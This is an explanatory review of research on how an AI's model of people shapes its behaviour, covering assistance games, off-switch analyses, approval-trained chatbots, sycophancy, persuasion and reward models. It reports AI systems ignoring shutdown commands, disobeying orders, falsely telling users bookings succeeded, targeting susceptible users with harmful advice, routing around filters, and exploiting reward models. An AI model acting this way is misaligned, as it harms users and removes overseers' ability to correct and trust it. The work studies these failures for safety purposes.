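An AI in Overcooked normally knows what counts as success. In an assistance game, the person and the AI share a reward function but only the person knows it, so the AI has to infer it from what she does. Until recently, researchers had solved such games only with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the AI can't see. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one. The AI predicts the finished house and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search for its own best move.

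A simulated builder made about 200 changes when working alone. With the assistant's help, the builder made 158, and the assistant built 27% of the house. With the best version of a standard learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together, the builder made 191 changes and the assistant built 7%. Real people rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with it than when they built alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections and, when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, removed others like them.

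To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of the builder, and they compared eight. Three of them show what kind of accuracy mattered:

| Model of the builder | Average log loss on the actions of people building alone | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the goal as well as it can | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
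| Real people | – | 80% |

The pure imitator predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated, so it built only half as much as people did. Centaur had a similar weakness when it played alone. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their final assistant with the model that also plans ahead, and models of this type seemed to produce the best assistants overall. The model with the lowest prediction error was therefore not the most useful model of people, even for an AI that fully shared their goal.

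The ratings of 3.1 and 1.7 compare whole training methods, so they can't be used to measure how much an accurate human model contributed. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) come closer to isolating that contribution in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their assistant only gives advice, of the form "have you considered doing this?", and the user decides. It infers the user's goal and biases from her responses.

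In one experiment, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make. Some overestimated demand and others underestimated it. Managers without help scored 123.7 on average. With an assistant that inferred each manager's bias, they scored 185.5, nearly as much as a fully automated system that knew the true reward function (187.6). With assistants that made the same assumption about every manager, they scored a little lower, at 175.5 when the assistant assumed no bias, 173.3 when it assumed pessimism and 179.9 when it assumed optimism. Inferring each manager's bias therefore helped, but assistants that didn't do so still provided at least 80% of the improvement.

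In an appendix, De Peuter and Kaski examine whether a more accurate user model improves advice. Simulated tourists chose sights for a day trip, and about half of them refused to consider anything more than 500 metres from their current route. After two interactions, the assistant could identify with 95% accuracy which tourists had this bias. Over the first five interactions, its estimate of the tourists' tastes improved and they accepted much more of its advice. Over the next five, the estimate kept improving but acceptance stayed level. Acceptance then fell, probably because few worthwhile changes to the trip remained. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test users with a bias that the assistant's model couldn't represent, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a real person.

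De Peuter and Kaski also tested an assistant that could change the itinerary directly. This helped the group that included biased tourists, partly because the assistant could add sights they would have refused to consider. It gave no significant advantage when nobody had the bias. The better an assistant understands a user's mistakes, the more it can achieve by bypassing her decisions, and the researchers warn that a highly accurate user model might let an assistant exploit her biases and weaken her control.

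### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest version of this choice. An AI is considering an action but doesn't know how valuable it would be to a person. The AI can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. It wants whatever is best for her, and switching off is worth 0.

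*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a form in which the action is good with probability p and bad otherwise. Suppose it is worth +4 to her with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. If the AI acts without asking, it expects

$$0.75\times 4+0.25\times(-8)=1.$$

If it defers to a person who is always right, she allows the action when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −8. The AI then expects

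$$0.75\times 4+0.25\times 0=3.$$

The AI gains by deferring because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good, much as free information helps in Good's theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the AI has any doubt about whether the action is good or bad.

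Now suppose she makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Deferring yields

$$0.75\times 0.9\times 4+0.25\times 0.1\times(-8)=2.5,$$

which the uncertain AI still prefers to 1. In this example it would keep deferring unless she erred more than 40% of the time. But an AI that knew the true value could act whenever it was +4 and switch itself off whenever it was −8. It would get 3 by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain of an action's value has no reason to avoid deferring only if the person never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, the toddler doesn't, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

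The change from deferring to ignoring her depends on how confident the AI is:

| AI's probability that the action is worth +4 | Expected value of acting | Expected value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 2.80 | 3.16 |
| 95% | 3.40 | 3.38 |
| 99% | 3.88 | 3.56 |

The AI stops deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time when its confidence reaches just under 95%, but it would keep deferring to someone who errs 1% of the time until its confidence reached about 99.5%.

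Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and let C be the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The advantage of deferring over the AI's next best option is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

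Here π′ measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises. The AI's reason to defer is its uncertainty, σ², multiplied by this responsiveness. The other term is the loss it would expect if she overruled it at random. When a better model of her preferences reduces σ² and leaves the rest much the same, deferring becomes less attractive.

Better knowledge of people doesn't always make an AI less deferential. An AI that knew a diner's preferences perfectly might still not know that the kitchen had put nuts in her dish. If she knew, the AI would have good reason to let her stop it. A more accurate estimate of how often a person errs can also increase deference. If the AI in the example wrongly believed that the person decided by tossing a coin, it would expect only 0.5 from deferring and would act without asking. Once it learned that she is right 90% of the time,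 it would defer.

### Warranted and unwarranted confidence

An AI that defers less does the person no harm by her own standards if its confidence is warranted. In the example, an AI that knows the true value gets her 3 on average instead of 2.5. If she also values making the decision herself, an AI that shared her goal would count that too.

Suppose instead that the AI is certain the action is worth +4, though the real odds are still 75 to 25. It always acts, so she gets an average of 1 instead of 2.5. Preventing her mistaken refusals adds 0.3 to her average, but overriding her correct refusals takes away 1.8.

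Between these extremes, the result depends on whether the AI is right more often than she is. Suppose the AI believes its predictor is right 95% of the time about whether the action is good. It will then follow the predictor and never ask her. If the belief is correct, she gets 2.75. If the predictor is right only 80% of the time, she gets 2.0, which is less than if the AI had always deferred. The AI would act the same way and expect 2.75 in both cases, so someone else has to check the predictor's accuracy on decisions where the right answer is known.

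Developers could make the AI less certain than its evidence justifies, so that it keeps asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many options. The AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. In the example, an AI that deferred despite having the 95% predictor would give up 0.25. Deferring would still be the better choice if there were more than a one-in-three chance that the predictor was right only 80% of the time.

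The game also makes the person's decision the AI's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with other sources, an AI might disable its off switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide for itself. In the example, an AI that could find out for certain would expect 3 from disabling the switch and only 2.5 from leaving it alone.

### Obedience while the AI learns

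In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) extend the question to an AI that receives many orders, learns about a person's preferences from each one, and then decides whether to follow it. They prove that the best possible AI follows every order only if the person always gives the best order. If she sometimes makes mistakes, an AI with a correct model can do better for her by sometimes disobeying.

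In the simulations, the AI obeyed less as it learned what the person wanted, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The more irrational she was, the more she eventually benefited from the AI using its own judgement, but the longer it took to learn her preferences. An early test of such an AI would show far more obedience than a later one, even though its goal had not changed.

These results assume that the AI's model of what people can want is correct. Suppose the model describes dishes only by spiciness and price, and a diner can choose a mild, cheap dish, one that is medium on both, or a hot, expensive one. She orders the medium dish because the others contain nuts. If the AI scores dishes by a weighted sum of spiciness and price, one of the other two will always score at least as high as the medium dish, whatever the weights. Because its model leaves out nuts, the AI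 will treat her order as a mistake and bring her something else.

Milli and colleagues found that an AI whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that follows every order. An AI whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient, and still did better than one that followed every order. They therefore recommend giving an AI a richer model than it may need. They also suggest treating early disobedience as a warning sign. An AI that uses the standard method of picking the preferences under which the person's orders are most probable should nearly always follow the first order. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing something, and it should be more obedient.

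### Why an off switch has to work when the model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the off-switch theorems fail in the situation people want an off switch for. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on her preferences. In 10% of cases, the AI's code contains a sign error that makes it count the −50 as +54.

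The faulty AI is uncertain about her preferences, as it should be according to the theory, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to shutting down whatever it learns about them. It therefore ignores her orders, and an off switch doesn't help if the AI can choose whether to obey it. In 5% of all cases, she loses 50 because the AI ignores her. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than she could gain in the other 95%.

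The outcome improves if the programmers make the AI shut down on command, whatever it has calculated. The person can order the safe action and then shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one, for an average value of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach the risky action without passing the point where it would receive the command, it will. Carey also considers rewarding the AI for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working AI shut itself down, which is worth nothing to the person. A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, and fails if avoiding it leaves the AI slightly better off.

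Earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume the AI draws correct conclusions about what the person wants. A sign error is crude, but subtler errors are likely, such as the mistaken models of human choice that Skalse and Abate studied. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small component programmers can verify, rather than on the AI's whole model of human preferences.

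### When the AI expects people to send the wrong signal

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth goes further and asks what happens if the AI's code is sound but the ideal conditions of the game don't hold. In his example, an AI called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it expects 40 from booking without asking. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, asking her first raises this to 40.5. But she might misspeak, or deceive herself about what she wants. If Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, it expects to do better by not asking.

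Neth uses this case to distinguish deferring from learning. Good's theorem still holds for Rob, so Rob never expects to lose by hearing what Alice thinks. But if Rob defers, it gives up the option of booking after she says no. At an error rate of 2%, an AI free to decide after hearing her answer would book the hotel whatever she said.

The threshold is so low partly because Rob expects little harm from booking the hotel. It thinks there is only a 10% chance that Alice would dislike it, and that the worst outcome is −10. In the earlier example, where the bad outcome was −8 and the good one only +4, the AI tolerated an error rate of up to 40%. So it seems reasonable for Rob to book the hotel, if its beliefs are reasonable. Neth objects that the game was supposed to make an AI safe even if its designers couldn't specify human preferences correctly. Once people can send misleading signals, the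 AI's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. He imagines an AI with a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky orange forever. The AI is confident in the plan and goes ahead without asking.

Designers could try to make the AI believe that people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts this would work, because an AI needs an accurate model of human psychology for many real tasks. He gives the example of the negotiation game Diplomacy, in which players routinely deceive one another.

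Neth also questions whether an AI would always value learning about people. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can favour avoiding information, because it might mislead. Exact updating on evidence also takes too much computation in many realistic problems. An AI that recognised this would give some probability to updating wrongly, and could sometimes rationally refuse free information. Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove an AI safe must choose between strong assumptions about how it reasons, which give strong guarantees that may not apply to real systems, and weak assumptions, which cover more systems but guarantee little.

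Another approach is to stop basing obedience on the AI's uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The AI should neither block nor cause the command, and should otherwise pursue its task effectively.

In the worked example, suppose the AI always obeys a command to stop but may also decide against an action itself. If it knows the action's true value, it never takes a bad action and loses only the good actions that the person stops by mistake, for an average of 2.7. If it is wrongly certain that the action is worth +4, it always proposes the action, and she stops it as often as before, for an average of 2.5. Compared with having an AI that always follows its own judgement, she loses 0.3 when the AI is right and gains 1.5 when it is wrong.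 She loses this protection if the AI finds a way to act before she can stop it, as the faulty AI in Carey's example does.

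## An AI rewarded for approval, engagement or persuasion

Developers can't directly measure a person's own goal, so they reward an AI for something they can record, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a changed answer on a survey. An AI that maximises such a reaction gets the same reward whether or not it helps the person, and a better model of people's reactions makes it easier for the AI to find ways to get the reaction without helping.

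### How a better model separates approval from benefit

Suppose a chatbot earns one point for each thumbs-up. Users bring it plans that would harm them, and it can either give honest advice or tell them what they hope to hear. Most users approve of honest advice 90% of the time and of flattery 30% of the time. For susceptible users, these figures are reversed. If 2% of users are susceptible and the chatbot can't tell which ones, always giving honest advice earns an average of 0.888 points, while always flattering earns 0.312. The chatbot therefore gives everyone honest advice, and approval works well as a reward.

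Now suppose the chatbot can identify the susceptible users perfectly. It flatters them, stays honest with everyone else, and averages 0.9. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the gain of 0.012, but every susceptible user now gets harmful advice. A rougher model of users might have done no damage, because susceptible users are rare. Flattering a user raises the average only if the user shows a sign that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest.

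If 60% of users were susceptible, the same improvement would do some good. A chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would flatter all of them, while one that could would give honest advice to the 40% who weren't susceptible. As in Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender, the effect of better knowledge depends on what the AI would have done without it. In the chatbot example, it hurts susceptible users who got honest advice only because the chatbot assumed they were typical.

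### Engagement

Social media companies rank posts by predicting how users will react to them. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

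In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and judged how each tweet's author felt, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

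The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users wanted to see the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the recent tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted to see its political tweets less, by 0.18. Milli and colleagues note that in Twitter's own experiments the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site.

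Ranking by predicted engagement therefore seems to have given users a little more of what they wanted in general but less of what they wanted in politics, where angry tweets attract reactions from people who would rather not see them. The audit compared this ranking with no such ranking, so we can't tell from it whether more accurate predictions would have made the political tweets worse. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the feeds of 715 American users, likewise treats engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

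### Learning whom to flatter

The chatbot in the example already had a way to identify susceptible users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training on user ratings can teach a chatbot to identify them (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more of what got a thumbs-up and less of what got a thumbs-down.

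In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another, therapy-like setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings when the chatbot supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them.

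Most real people seeking therapy wouldn't reward harmful behavior, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The trained chatbot behaved harmfully with the susceptible users and appropriately with nearly everyone else. It still learned to target susceptible users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished them.

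This targeting is hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the tests. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as harmful.

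These users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice. So the experiment doesn't measure how common such people are or how far a chatbot could influence them. But it shows that rewarding approval can produce a chatbot that gives good advice to 98% of users and harms the rest. Williams and colleagues add that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person who will grade it. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

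### A sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update about three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

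Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A more accurate forecast of those users' approval would only have strengthened the case for releasing the model.

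OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The company also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence that memory increased it generally.

### Memory and user profiles

Researchers have since tested whether a chatbot becomes more sycophantic when it has information about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five language models requests for personal advice, with and without these people's conversations as context, and measured how often the models avoided suggesting that the user had done anything wrong.

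A short memory profile of the user was associated with a 45% increase in this kind of agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. Agreement also rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini when the models received an artificial conversation unrelated to the user. So some of the increase came from having any earlier conversation, rather than from information about the user.

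Accuracy mattered more when Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain political topics. Participants rated how accurately each model had inferred their politics and how closely its explanations reflected their views. Explanations came roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to a participant's views on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views accurately. This result compares participants whose views the models could infer with participants whose views they couldn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. It is also debatable whether this mirroring is harmful, since it may help readers understand an explanation by starting from their own outlook, but may also keep them from learning that other outlooks exist.

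*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a more consistent effect. Putting a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. Conversation related to the user, without a profile, increased it by only 1.70 to 2.55 points. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. The paper recommends that developers summarise profiles differently, or leave them out, when a user needs correcting.

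These increases don't necessarily come from the model learning what a particular person likes to hear. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models answered the same questions for different user personas. In 57.8% of the cases of sycophancy, at least three quarters of the personas led to a sycophantic answer to the same question, while a quarter or fewer did in only 5.5% of cases. The models seem to have become more agreeable mostly because they had a profile, whatever it contained.

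Accurate information about a user can also help a chatbot disagree with her. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, includes questions that wrongly assume the user once told the chatbot something. A chatbot with a reliable record of what she said can correct her, if it puts accuracy ahead of agreement.

### How much does it help to know the individual?

Political persuasion offers a clearer test, because researchers can vary what the AI knows about people and measure how far their opinions move. Many people fear that an AI could use personal data to find the argument most likely to persuade each voter.

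*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to support this fear. In the study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents had basic information about the participant, such as age and gender. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would move towards its side were 81.2% higher than with human opponents. In an earlier working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 without the information had no statistically significant advantage over people.

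Showing that the personal information made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with the information directly against GPT-4 without it. The 2025 paper originally reported a significant difference in that comparison (p = 0.04). *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, fixed a calculation error and revised the estimate to a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (p = 0.07). The study is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or none.

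A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. They put a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it in the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such information together with nine facts such as age and party, or used the same data to train a reward model that chose among possible replies. On average, personal information moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Other changes usually added more:

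| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, leading commercial models | 0.63 |

The last two rows also involve a model of people, but of people in general rather than an individual. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the AI produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. In open-source models, knowing which replies usually work increased persuasion about five times as much as knowing about the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it helped commercial models less because their possible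 replies were more alike, so there was less to choose from.

The most persuasive replies usually contained the most facts, or at least the most checkable claims. Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as reframing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

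Quantity also explains much of AI's advantage over skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The AI's advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary people, 5.6 over the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 over elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

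The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters did. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list is also more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing. If that is the reason, making many claims partly makes up for not knowing the person. For example, if each claim had a 5% chance of swaying her, 12 claims would have a 46% chance of including one that works, and 37 would have an 85% chance. An AI that knew her perfectly would need only one, so personal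 knowledge might be worth more in a short message than in a long chat, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

Personal data had only a small effect in these studies, as we would expect from the dish example. If presenting many facts is the best way to persuade almost everyone, knowing more about a person rarely changes how the AI should persuade them. The therapy chatbot was different because the answer that pleased a susceptible user displeased everyone else. Personal knowledge should therefore matter most where people react in opposite ways to the same thing. The persuasion experiments also used only a few facts about each person, whereas a chatbot with a long memory could draw on months of conversation.

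Persuasion can leave people better informed, but in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. People's sense that the AI had lied was also almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), so they couldn't tell when they were being misled. An AI rewarded for persuasion would therefore have no reason to prefer true claims, even if it predicted opinion change perfectly.

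The same general skill also increased charitable donations. In another part of the study, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues think this ability could give influence to organisations with access to the best systems. It could also give influence to the companies that supply those systems, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

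Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also could not detect any lasting effect on donations after about four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

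### When a poor model causes the harm

An AI with an inaccurate model of people can also become sycophantic, even when users prefer honesty, as *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically. In that case, correcting the model may help users.

In their model, a chatbot either agrees with a mistaken user or honestly corrects her. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The chatbot tries to maximise approval, but it wrongly assumes that the two probabilities must add up to 1, so that anything that makes agreement more popular makes honesty less popular. It estimates a single number, θ, for approval of agreement, and takes approval of honesty to be 1 − θ. If it agrees a share s of the time, the estimate that best fits its experience is

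$$\theta = s\,p_S+(1-s)(1-p_H).$$

The chatbot agrees if θ is above one half and is honest if it is below.

Suppose users approve of honesty 80% of the time and of agreement 60% of the time, but a chatbot assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it sees 60% approval and concludes that honesty would earn only 40%, so it keeps agreeing and never discovers its mistake. If it is always honest, it sees 80% approval and concludes that agreement would earn only 20%, so it stays honest. A chatbot that starts out agreeing more than 75% of the time will end up always agreeing, while one that starts below 75% will end up always honest.

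With a correct model, the chatbot would simply compare 80% with 60% and choose honesty. But a correct model doesn't always lead to honesty:

| Approval of honesty | Approval of agreement | Chatbot with the wrong model | Chatbot with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | honest | honest |
| 80% | 60% | honest or agreeing, depending on where it starts | honest |
| 60% | 80% | honest or agreeing, depending on where it starts | agreeing |
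| 40% | 20% | keeps switching | honest |

In the third row, an initially honest chatbot would stay honest only because it was wrong about what its users approve of. If its developer corrected its model of them, it would start agreeing with users' mistakes and earn more approval. Such a correction helps users if they approve of honesty more than agreement, and otherwise harms them. The users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it, so they may have been closer to the third row than to the second.

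Xu and colleagues report that six families of language models showed the predicted patterns in experiments. However, the mistake in their example is unusually persistent. A chatbot that could estimate the two approval rates separately, and occasionally tried both kinds of answer, would soon discover which earned more approval. The researchers acknowledge that real mistakes can take many other forms. They propose that developers design an AI's beliefs so that unsafe behaviour never looks worthwhile. But where agreement does earn more approval, the developer would have to either give the AI false beliefs or change the reward.

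### Would rewarding long-term satisfaction help?

Changing the reward is the most natural response to this evidence. In its first statement on GPT-4o, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Perhaps an AI should be judged by how satisfied people are later, or by what they say they value after having time to think.

Basing the reward on users' later opinions would remove some of the worst incentives. A user may give a thumbs-up when a chatbot falsely tells her that her ticket is booked, but she won't be satisfied when she gets to the airport. If the chatbot's reward depended on her opinion at that point, lying about the booking would no longer increase its reward, and a chatbot with a better model of her reactions would be more likely to foresee that.

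Milli and colleagues tried a version of this on the tweets from their audit. They chose the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. This selection contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking. But partisan hostility fell mostly because the selection left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed at about the same level. Whether this gives people what they want depends on whether they would still prefer to hear from their own side after reflection.

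The audit also gives a reason to doubt that long-term measures are enough. Readers reported that the algorithm's tweets made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the tweets to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their ranking algorithms for whether users keep coming back. The result is only indirect evidence, since the algorithm still ranked tweets by predicted engagement, but it suggests that people may return to something that regularly makes them angry.

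Waiting longer also doesn't help with harm that the person never discovers. Someone who changed her mind because of a false claim may remain satisfied with the conversation, and so may a traveller whom the booking chatbot talked out of her trip.

A later reward also gives the AI more time to influence the judgement that determines the reward. Suppose a susceptible user approves of flattery 90% of the time at first but only 20% of the time a month later, once her plan has gone wrong, while she approves of honest advice 60% of the time at that point. A chatbot rewarded after a month would choose honesty. But if it could also flatter her and then persuade her that someone else was to blame for the failure, it would get her approval 70% of the time. To do this, it would have to know which excuse she would believe, which requires a better model of her than simple flattery does.

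Nobody has shown in a realistic experiment that an AI manipulates people more when it plans further ahead. Williams and colleagues cite theoretical work that predicts this, but when they rewarded their chatbot over up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce a clear increase in harm. They expect manipulation to become a bigger problem as training methods improve.

A better measure of satisfaction still helps, because it leaves fewer cases in which an AI gains by harming the user. In the remaining cases, a more accurate model of the user's reactions would still help the AI harm her. Developers can address some of these cases with judgements that don't come from the user. Milli and colleagues found that when people wanted several tweets equally, choosing the less hostile ones greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. OpenAI now says that it will block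 a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even if users in its tests like the model. But an AI can also learn to get around outside judgements, as the booking chatbot did when it stopped lying and began to discourage travellers instead.

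## A preference model used to train another AI

During training, a chatbot produces far more answers than people could rate, so developers commonly have a reward model rate them instead. Experiments since 2024 have repeatedly found that training with a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better chatbot, even though a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes about what people prefer.

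### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually starts with a language model that has already learned from examples of good answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. The language model then writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm from a family called policy gradient adjusts the language model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. In the standard form, training maximises

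$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained model}\,\|\,\text{original model}).$$

The second term penalises the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, which helps it keep abilities it already had. λ sets the size of the penalty.

The preference model's score is a proxy for the true reward, which is how well an answer satisfies the preferences behind the comparisons. This reward is closer to approval than to actual preferences.

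A language model trained for long enough against an imperfect reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that its score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem, which they called over-optimisation, in 2022. In 2024, Yanjun Chen and colleagues reported that more accurate reward models did not always produce better language models, which they called the "accuracy paradox".

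*R-Align* (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, in separate runs with two reward models that performed about equally well on three accuracy benchmarks. The reward score rose steadily in both runs. Qwen3-8B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following with one reward model, but its average result on those tests collapsed with the other.

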